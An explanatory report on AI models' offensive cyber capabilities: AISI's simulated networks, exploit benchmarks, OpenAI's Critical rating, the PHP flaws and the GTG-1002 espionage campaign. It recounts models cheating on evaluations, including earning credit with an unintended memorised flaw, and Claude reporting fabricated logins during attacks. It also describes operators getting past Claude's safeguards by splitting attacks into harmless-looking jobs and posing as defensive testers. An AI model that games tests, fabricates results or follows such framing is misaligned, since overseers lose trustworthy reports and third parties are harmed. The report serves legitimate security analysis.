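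The sample is also limited to Claude users whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail to classify. It probably underrepresents careful attackers and people who run open models on their own computers, as the phishing researchers in Germany did. The fall in phishing could therefore mean that phishers lost interest in AI, that they moved to models nobody monitors, or that Anthropic got better at catching other misuse. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk scores.

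The sample also can't show what share of attacks involve AI, because it leaves out attacks that didn't. It records what people used the model for, not how much time or money they saved or whether the attack would have failed without AI. The 6.5% figure for lateral movement could be low because AI was poor at it, or because few of these people got far enough into a network to need it.

ATT&CK had no entry for agents that chain techniques together, and Anthropic notes that it also had none for agents that choose their own targets. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories for such behaviour that span the existing tactics. MITRE's October release goes some way towards that by adding AI techniques.

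The DeepMind cost estimates have a similar gap. The experts divided the cost of each attack among seven phases, with no separate entry for reading the results of one phase and deciding what to do in the next. Someone on a human team has to do that work throughout the attack, and an agent that took it over would let one operator run many intrusions at once. Thirty commands per challenge leave little room to test this ability. A better test is a simulated company network in which the agent starts with a single foothold and must find its own way to the goal.

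## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company networks

Engineers call a simulated network of this kind a cyber range. AISI gives an AI agent a goal inside the range, such as finding protected data, and the agent works towards it alone over many steps. AI models solved three AISI ranges in 2026: The Last Ones in April, Cooling Tower in May, and Zero Energy, a much better defended range that AISI reported on in December.

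### Why puzzle scores say little about whole attacks

Before it had ranges, AISI mostly used capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles like the 50 in the DeepMind test. Models have improved quickly at these challenges. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model succeeded on such tasks 73% of the time.

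A hacking puzzle tests one skill at a time, and whoever attempts it knows there is a flaw to find. An attacker in a company network has to choose among many machines, most of which are no use to the attack, and may need a password found ten hours earlier. AISI notes that real attacks chain dozens of steps across several machines and parts of a network, which can take human experts days or weeks.

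Mistakes also compound over a long chain. An agent that got each step right 90% of the time and could not retry would finish a chain of 32 steps in only 3% of its runs. At 99% per step, it would finish 72% of them. An improvement that would look modest in puzzle scores can therefore turn an agent that almost never completes an attack into one that usually does. Real agents can retry, so their success also depends on whether they notice that something has failed and try another way.

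Ranges take months to build, and each run is long. If an agent can't get past one step, the run doesn't show how well it would have done on the later ones.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. The agent has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal logins, move between machines and figure out how unfamiliar programs work. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The agents worked from Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with standard hacking tools, and could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. When a run became too long for the model to process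 at once, software condensed the earlier part.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, so the seven unsuccessful attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees such skills as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, not only of training for hacking. If so, a company could produce a model capable of cyberattacks without intending to.

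In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, The Decoder reported. With only ten runs per version, chance would put the newer one at least this far ahead nearly one time in five even if the two were equally good.

The better evidence of progress that month came from Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system (operational technology), the kind of computer system that runs physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Mythos Preview had failed to complete this range in April. It got stuck in the IT sections, so AISI cautioned that the failure didn't necessarily show a lack of skill with industrial systems. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could lie between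 about 7% and 65%.

AISI concluded from the April results that, once given access to a network, Mythos Preview could on its own attack at least small company systems that were weakly defended and vulnerable. The agents faced no defenders or defensive software and were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company, and it began building a range that would more closely resemble one.

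### Zero Energy, a hardened network with no planted route

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the American security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security authority, helped review the design. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy.

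The earlier ranges contained a series of deliberate weaknesses, so a solution was certain to exist. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new range had stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model could solve it only by finding a weakness its designers didn't know about.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Office work, systems management and research each have their own installation of Active Directory, the Microsoft software that manages accounts and permissions on a Windows network. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, and the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic and run security software to catch malicious programs. The agent starts without a login, on a Kali Linux machine that can reach the network.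 Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that it ran all the tests with internet access turned off.

The agent's goal was to obtain the password hash of the built-in administrator account in the research part of the network. A hash is a scrambled form of the password that Windows stores and accepts in place of the password for some kinds of login, so anyone who has the administrator's hash can usually take control of every Windows machine in that part of the network. The agent didn't have to unscramble the hash or break any encryption. Zero Energy therefore tests whether an agent can break into systems and steal a secret, much as intruders on real networks copy private keys from machines they already control.

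AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that solved the range | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time per solution | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost per solution | – | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run, at about $2.30 per million. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

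The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which implies with 95% confidence that it solves this range at least 78% of the time. This reliability also keeps the cost down, because an attacker using a model that succeeded in only 3 of 10 runs would have to pay for more than three runs per success on average. At the $500,000 salary that Rodriguez and colleagues assumed for their DeepMind cost estimates, $168 pays for about 40 minutes of a security expert's time.

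AISI gave the models only the goal. To reach it, they formed hypotheses about how the hardened services worked, designed experiments to test these hypotheses, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of cryptography, the protocols that the machines use to communicate, and how the operating system works internally. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

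The Astra models built tools and decided what to do after each result for many hours without help. Building tools is part of weaponization, the most expensive phase in the DeepMind estimates. Those estimates left out the work of deciding what to do next. AISI considers the models' results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both as "Critical" for cyber capability.

### How much the caveats matter

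The most important caveat is that the test left out the people who would normally respond to an attack. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security operations centre (the team that watches a company's alerts) and no human or AI responders. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, and a competent team might have noticed strange connections early on and cut off the machine they came from. The agent also had no reason to avoid detection. Methods that are harder to detect might take longer, or might not exist for some steps.

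But many companies have no such team on duty at night. Had the fastest run started at 11 p.m., it would have finished by 4:20 a.m. The models also succeeded despite the automatic protection, so the lack of human responders in the test is little reassurance to a company that relies on its security software alone.

AISI also turned off a set of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because they didn't work well on a simulated machine running inside another one. Credential Guard keeps users' stored login secrets in an isolated part of memory, where even an intruder with administrator rights has trouble reading them. It doesn't protect the test's goal, the administrator's password hash, because that hash is in Active Directory's central account database. But turning it off could have made it easier to steal other logins along the way, and only a rerun with it on would show whether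 the attacks depended on that.

The software in the range was also slightly out of date. Its patches dated from before September 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. A company that installs every update immediately would have closed some of the holes that were open in the range, but many companies are two months behind, so this difference matters little for them.

A misconfigured router caused a more awkward problem by letting the agent fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. The agent could then reach protected internal services and the domain controllers, the servers that check everyone's logins, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI describes the result as starting from "assumed compromise", as if the agent were already inside the network, though still without a login.

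So the test is weak evidence of whether agents can get into a company from outside. Attackers can often get past that stage by buying access or tricking an employee, and phishing may also give them an employee's login, which the models lacked. But the mistake also gave the models access that a phished office laptop wouldn't have in a well-isolated company. Such a laptop would need to reach the servers that check its own user's login, but it would be kept away from the research division's login servers. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test agents from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

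It is less clear whether the simulated company's simplicity makes it easier or harder to attack than a real one. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on its own premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services to check logins and manage security. An attack that works on local Windows servers may fail against a cloud provider that watches for odd logins across thousands of customers. But Zero Energy also has no real users or forgotten old servers. Established companies have reused passwords and unpatched machines, which give attackers some of their easiest openings.

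The models' safeguards were also off. The public versions have safeguards meant to stop people from using them this way, and OpenAI monitors accounts for misuse. These measures limit who can use the capability today without changing what the models can do. They protect less against people who find ways around the safeguards, and not at all against someone who has stolen the model or runs an equally capable one without safeguards.

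The goal was narrow. A criminal who controls the research network still has to find the valuable files, copy them out and turn them into money. Control of the administrator account makes finding and copying the files much easier, but it doesn't help the criminal profit from them.

Other features of the test probably made the models look weaker than they are. According to AISI, the agents might have done better with more capable supporting software, more money to spend or a person guiding them. The agents worked without human help, but an expert who stepped in when the agent got stuck might finish sooner than either would alone. AISI therefore treats the results as a minimum.

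### What the NCSC concluded

On the day of the results, the NCSC published its own assessment by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh. The assessment, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), argues that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh wrote that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, and that it provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Both limits follow from the test's design, which had no responders and used an artificial network.

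He did consider it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. Nobody has tested this on a sample of real companies, but his judgement is reasonable because Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. A criminal gang that will take any victim also doesn't need a reliable method. If an agent gets into only one company in 50 and spends $168 on each, every success costs $8,400 in model usage, plus the cost of the initial footholds. The true figure would probably be higher, because an agent that fails may use up its whole budget first, but the gang could still profit from victims who pay ransoms in the hundreds of thousands.

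The NCSC advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It wants them to take services off the internet that don't need to be there, fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, watch continuously for intrusions, and disconnect old systems that they can't patch or monitor. It also wants them to protect administrator accounts, keep tested backups and practise their response to an attack. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice is new, but said it is more urgent. Measures that work against human intruders also work against agents because the agents, though fast, still have to get through the same stages. Rapid patching will be the hardest measure for many organisations, since an untested update can itself take down a hospital's or factory's systems.

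### Time horizons, and why AISI's measure hit its ceiling

Even an impressive result on one simulated network is little evidence of how fast models are improving. To track that, AISI uses a time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at a chosen rate, such as 50%, on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model may finish them in ten minutes, and it can't necessarily work for two hours.

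To estimate the horizon, researchers run a model on many tasks of different lengths and fit a curve to its successes. A common choice is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The choice of success rate makes a large difference. With β = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of only one hour, so two estimates are comparable only if they use the same rate.

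At the end of 2025, the British government reported that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that by February 2026 AISI had lowered its estimate to under five months, and that the strongest models since then have improved even faster. Over two years, a task length of one hour would grow to 8 hours if it doubled every eight months, and to about 28 hours if it doubled every five.

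In May, The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had saturated AISI's test suite, meaning that they solved too much of it for the suite to measure how good they were. The formula's estimates become unreliable when a model solves nearly every task. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take a person ten hours, β is 1, and a model gets 20 tries. If it succeeds 18 times, its estimated horizon is 90 hours. With 19 successes, the estimate is 190 hours, and with 20 it has no upper limit. One run can therefore double or halve the estimate, and none of the data comes from tasks anywhere near that long.

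The same models also beat the earlier trend by a wide margin, which may mean that progress sped up or that the estimates became unreliable near the limit of what the tests can measure. Results on the ranges suggest that progress did speed up. The newer Mythos Preview finished more than half its runs on The Last Ones, which AISI expects to take a person 20 hours, and only months later the Astra models solved a much harder network every time. But there are too few ranges to estimate a new doubling time.

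A low token limit also makes the measured horizon too short for an attacker who can use more tokens. In a comparison of open and closed models, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its narrow tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra used 29 times as many in its median run on Zero Energy. AISI has found that raising such limits changes both the measured ability of models and the apparent speed of progress.

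Cheating can also distort the results. In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model solves a ten-hour task through a shortcut that the designers overlooked, it gets credit for ten hours of ability when it has shown much less. But cheating can be hard to distinguish from hacking. An agent that uses a misconfigured router to skip part of a range has spoiled the measurement, but it has also done what a real intruder would do.

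### How long until anyone can run such a model

OpenAI can block or ban people who misuse its models. It can't do this with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, because anyone can run such a model on their own hardware and remove its safeguards. Safeguards can therefore keep a new capability from most attackers for roughly as long as open models take to catch up with closed ones.

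In July 2026, AISI estimated this lag from 70 narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the most capable models released four months before it. Based on this result and those for another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

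Haigh uses a slightly narrower lag of four to six months and expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so that lag would put an open equivalent between mid-March and mid-May 2027.

That date is less certain than it looks, because AISI measured the lag on isolated tasks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6's puzzle scores, but Opus 4.6 itself completed only half the steps of The Last Ones on average. An open model could catch up on puzzles and still fall short on a long attack, where small differences in reliability compound. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while its successor solved it on every attempt, so there may be a threshold of ability that open models will take longer than usual to cross. A joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that another open model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading closed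 American models on cyber capability.

By a rough calculation, open models are as far behind closed models as before in the length of the tasks they can do, even though the lag in months has shrunk. If task length doubles every D months, a lag of L months puts closed models ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). In 2025, the lag was about eight months and the doubling time was eight months, so closed models were ahead by a factor of two. With a lag of five and a half months and a doubling time of five, they are ahead by a factor of 2.1. The shorter lag does leave defenders two or three months less to prepare before a new attack capability becomes available to everyone.

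## GPT-6 Astra and unknown software flaws

To solve Zero Energy, the Astra models had to find weaknesses that the network's designers had missed. OpenAI had already seen GPT-6 Astra find such weaknesses in widely used software. On 1 September 2026, about three months before AISI's report, OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High".

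The ratings come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding which models need extra safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- Without human intervention, it can find and write working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise a new attack strategy and carry it out from start to finish against hardened targets.

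A hardened system has strong defences switched on and the easy openings closed. These defences make exploiting a flaw much harder than finding it.

### From a flaw to a working attack

Someone who wants to take over a computer through an unknown flaw has four jobs to do:

1. Find the flaw.
2. Show that an attacker can reach it. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, by a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, points out that the faulty code may not run in the configuration people use, or that an outsider's input may never get to it. A proof of concept is a demonstration that triggers the flaw, often by crashing the program.
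3. Write a reliable exploit, which makes the program do something useful to the attacker instead of just crashing. An attacker may get only one try, so an exploit that works one time in ten is worth much less than one that nearly always works.
4. Chain several exploits together to get past the remaining defences.

Most of the flaws in this section are memory-safety flaws. Most operating systems and browsers are written in C and C++, which let a program write outside the memory it has set aside. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a simple case in the operating system FreeBSD. Its file-sharing service copied part of each incoming message into a space with 96 bytes of room, but accepted up to 400 bytes. Up to 304 bytes could therefore overwrite whatever came next in memory, including the record of which instruction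 to run next, and an attacker who changed that record could take control of the program.

Modern systems have several defences against this. Address randomisation moves code and data to new places in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know which addresses to target and usually needs another flaw that reveals them. A sandbox confines risky code. Browsers, for instance, run a web page's code in a process that can't open the user's files, so an attacker who takes over that process still has to break out of it. Even then, the attacker may have only an ordinary user's rights and need another flaw to gain an administrator's, which is called privilege escalation. An attacker may therefore need three or four working exploits in a row to take over a whole computer through a web page.

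### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to look for software flaws with a simple set-up. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. Many copies worked in parallel, each starting from a different file, and another copy then checked whether the reported flaws were real and important. Professional reviewers examined 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

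Carlini and colleagues reported thousands of serious flaws, but maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them at the time of the report, so outsiders could check very few. The flaws made public included a 27-year-old one that let anyone crash a computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The thousand runs that searched OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

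Mythos Preview's results varied much more on the later jobs. It exploited the FreeBSD flaw without human help after the first request, and gained complete control of a server without a login. FreeBSD was easier to attack here because the usual check for overwritten memory was missing at that spot, and the system doesn't randomise where its core loads. Linux has more layers of defence. Mythos Preview found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but couldn't exploit any of them after several thousand scans. It did better when it started with an ordinary user's account, and in nearly a dozen cases it chained two to four flaws to gain full control. It also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers apart on shared hardware, but couldn't write a working exploit for it.

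Mythos Preview was still a large improvement over Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

People still helped with some of the most impressive results. The model found browser flaws and built the first exploits by itself, but Anthropic's staff then worked with it to make those exploits more severe. One exploit became a web page that let the attacker write directly to the core of a visitor's operating system.

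### ExploitBench and its perfect score

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far models get between triggering a flaw and taking control. It used 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge. Each model received the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, so it didn't have to find the flaw itself. It had three runs at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per run, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool.

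The benchmark awards credit for 16 abilities, all checked by software without an AI judge. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, the grader hides a random number at a changing address and checks whether the exploit returns it. For full credit, the exploit has to give the program's main thread a random new name, which ordinary JavaScript can't do. To guard against lucky guesses, the exploit must pass three times in a row under different random conditions.

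| Model | Triggered the flaw (of 41) | Gained abilities inside V8's sandbox | Gained abilities beyond it | Ran its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |

V8's own sandbox stopped nearly every model except Mythos Preview, though GPT-5.5 exploited one flaw to run its own code when it used OpenAI's coding tool instead of the benchmark's standard software. Mythos Preview's 123 runs cost $204 each, or about $25,000 in total, which is $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws.

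GPT-6 Astra then scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) counts the best of five attempts per flaw instead of three, but the extra attempts probably explain little of the gap. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), three more runs of Mythos Preview, with coaching along the way, raised the number of flaws it exploited only from 18 to 21.

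Memorization is a more serious problem. All 41 flaws were public, and OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, a 2023 flaw in V8. It then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that one to run its code. The benchmark gave it full credit, because the grader checks only whether the attacker's code ran, not which flaw it used. Mythos Preview had a much lower total score but showed more skill on the 2023 flaw. It exploited that flaw directly, using a plan that Lee had once discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex.

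Models often exploit a flaw other than the intended one. ExploitGym, a larger benchmark, uses an AI judge to check for this. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview obtained the hidden proof of success in 226 of the benchmark's tasks, but used the intended flaw in only 157 of them. The difference matters to researchers who want to know whether the model can turn a new flaw into an exploit.

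OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra can't have memorised these flaws, though it may still have remembered techniques from older exploits, as human experts do. It ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. OpenAI ran the test with the access it gives approved defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme, and the default version of Astra refuses more of this work.

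### A browser in 41 hours

V8 is only one part of a browser, and the benchmarks gave the model a starting point. OpenAI's security experts ran two further tests without these limits. They gave Astra the source code and builds of a widely used browser and of an operating system, along with standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of the task). The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

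Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version, and asked the model to adapt its exploit to that version, which took another 12 hours. Opening an HTML file in the browser then let the attacker escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer. On the operating system, the model went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

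These are the strongest results behind the rating, because they cover all four jobs on real, current products. The browser result clearly involved a chain of exploits, but it is less clear that the operating-system result did. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that Astra had combined several flaws in the operating system, but wrote in the system card that it had completed the exploit with one. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts or the cost of either test, so it is unclear how reliably Astra could repeat the results. Having the source code was also a real help to Astra. Attackers have it for open-source products, but would usually have to reverse-engineer closed ones.

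Humans played a small role. If nobody had noticed that the first build was missing protections, the model might have stopped at an exploit that didn't work on the browsers people actually use.

### FrontierCyber, where most attacks still failed

Irregular, working with OpenAI, also tested Astra. Its FrontierCyber benchmark consists of real phones, databases, browsers and other systems, with no planted flaws and no hints about where to look. Each challenge has a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file. To prove it has succeeded, the model must retrieve a hidden value that only a working attack reveals. Some challenges use older software with known flaws, but many require the model to find a new one.

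Nobody knows in advance how hard such a challenge is, or whether it has a solution at all. Irregular estimates the difficulty beforehand from things like how closely experts have already examined the software and how many exploits an attacker would probably have to chain. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
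| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |

The difficulty labels don't seem very accurate. Astra solved more of the Hard challenges than the Medium ones, and Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. The zero in the Elite row doesn't rule out some ability at that level, because a model that solves 30% of such challenges would still fail all seven about 8% of the time.

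Irregular reports that Astra found a zero-day in a popular open-source database that let anyone with network access to the server run commands on it. On an up-to-date phone, Astra found a way for an app that could only read text messages to change or delete them. It also took over a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed another exploit to escape it. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

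This result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own browser test, in which Astra beat the official release. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI gave the model more time and computing power. OpenAI let it work for 41 hours with dozens of subagents, while Irregular probably allowed much less for each of its 226 challenges, though it doesn't state how many attempts it allowed. If that explains the difference, the benchmark understates what a patient, well-funded attacker could do with Astra but fairly measures what a model does on a modest budget.

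One skill hardly improved at all. In Irregular's separate tests of evading detection, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%.

### Does Astra meet the threshold?

OpenAI doesn't state which of its two conditions Astra meets, but its summary of the rating closely follows the one about zero-day exploits. The browser and operating-system tests fit most of that condition, but they may not satisfy the word "many", because OpenAI has described only two hardened products that Astra broke into. In another internal test, Astra broke 10 of 22 smaller targets, such as file readers and network filters, while Sol broke one. But these targets were modelled on components that OpenAI surrounds with further layers of protection, so an attacker who broke one would still have to get past those layers.

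OpenAI had less evidence in September for the condition about complete attacks. Astra had solved nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. AISI's Zero Energy results are stronger evidence, but they came later.

Rating the model Critical was still sensible. If OpenAI was too cautious, the rating caused some delay and annoyed some security researchers. Waiting until Astra had broken into a dozen hardened products would have meant releasing it with weaker safeguards in the meantime.

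Neither condition covers cryptanalysis, and neither do the thresholds of Anthropic and the other companies in the Frontier Model Forum's comparison. OpenAI's three catastrophe scenarios don't mention cryptanalysis either. The scenarios are an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, an attack on infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system.

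The omission could matter if a model found a fast way to break a widely used cipher. This would not be a flaw in a particular product, so the condition about zero-day exploits would not obviously apply. The other condition might apply, but only if the model could also use its discovery in a complete attack. A company could therefore follow these rules and still release a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at breaking ciphers. The gap does not include errors in cryptographic software, some of which Mythos Preview also found, because those are ordinary software flaws.

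### The PHP flaws and the exploits that didn't work

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, showed that turning a known flaw into a usable attack can take a lot of work. In the first, PHP runs out of memory while handling a request, stops, and leaves behind incomplete data that its clean-up code then treats as complete. An attacker who arranges this data carefully can run code on the server without logging in. The second, related flaw causes PHP to use memory it has already released.

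According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, researchers from the security firm Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026 and identified an exploitable flaw on 11 August. The PHP Foundation had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but hadn't found a way to exploit it. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High. They built their exploits partly with AI and partly with their own expertise, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which cites an article in WIRED. So the AI's main contribution was to help turn an old, seemingly harmless bug into a practical attack.

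The PHP Foundation released patches on 21 October, and people soon published hundreds of exploits that didn't work, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. TecnoAndroid's *PHP2Shell* explains that some assumed settings no sensible administrator would use, some needed a second flaw in the website's own code, and others could only crash the server. In TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, security researcher Yotam Perkal says that many were AI-written and that most couldn't reliably get past address randomisation. An attacker also needs to know exactly which version and build of PHP the server runs.

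Many of these authors had written only a proof of concept and called it an exploit. Security teams still had to spend time checking each claimed exploit.

The number of attacks was just as misleading. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October, one Dutch laboratory's decoy servers and sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. The clearest proof of success came from another researcher's decoys, where attackers gained control 35 times, but he had deliberately made those decoys easy to attack. The security firms Palo Alto Networks and Sophos each reported a successful attack on a real organisation and then withdrew the claim.

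A few experts wrote much better exploits. VulnCheck, a security company, built one that works on several PHP versions with address randomisation switched on, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. The head of another security firm, Trail of Bits, described an unpublished exploit that works on standard servers under normal load and gives the attacker full control of the machine. If a similar exploit became public, anyone could copy it, even if they knew little about PHP's memory.

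Many servers would still be open to it. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) cites a count of 32.5 million vulnerable PHP services almost a week after the patches came out. The count relies on the version each server reports, so it may include servers whose administrators installed the fix without changing the version number. But most of the vulnerable servers ran PHP 7.4, which last received an update four years ago and won't get an official fix for these flaws.

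## Attacks on real organisations by AI agents

In most of the known intrusions by AI agents, the attackers got in with a weak or stolen password, or through a flaw that already had a patch. An attacker who can choose among millions of unpatched servers doesn't need a chain of browser exploits. The changes between late 2025 and late 2026 were that agents did more of the work and one operator could attack more organisations at once.

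### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

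The operators built software that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or checking whether a login worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and that it was helping with defensive tests.

| Stage | What Claude did | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
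| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Picked the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the networks of several targets at once | Very little |
| Exploiting a flaw | Found the flaw, then wrote and tested an exploit (1–4 hours) | Approved the attack (2–10 minutes) |
| Moving through the network | Collected logins and tested what each one opened | Reviewed the logins and approved their use on sensitive systems |
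| Stealing data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value (2–6 hours) | Approved what to copy out (5–20 minutes) |
| Keeping records | Wrote notes that let another operator take over | Passed access to other teams, apparently |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the volume and speed of the requests, which peaked at several operations a second, far faster than a person can type. This estimate measures the amount of activity and doesn't account for its difficulty or importance. People built the software, picked every target and decided whether to go ahead at each point where the risk rose. The attack couldn't continue without the operators, although in the two stages with timings they spent only about 3–6% as long as Claude did.

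Claude also made things up, reporting logins that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It is probably a smaller obstacle for logins, which a program can test in a second, than for judgements about which of a million stolen documents matter.

Most of GTG-1002's tools were ordinary open-source ones, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group's own programming went mainly into connecting these tools to Claude. The DeepMind cost estimates left out this coordination work, and the group had handed most of it to Claude by September 2025.

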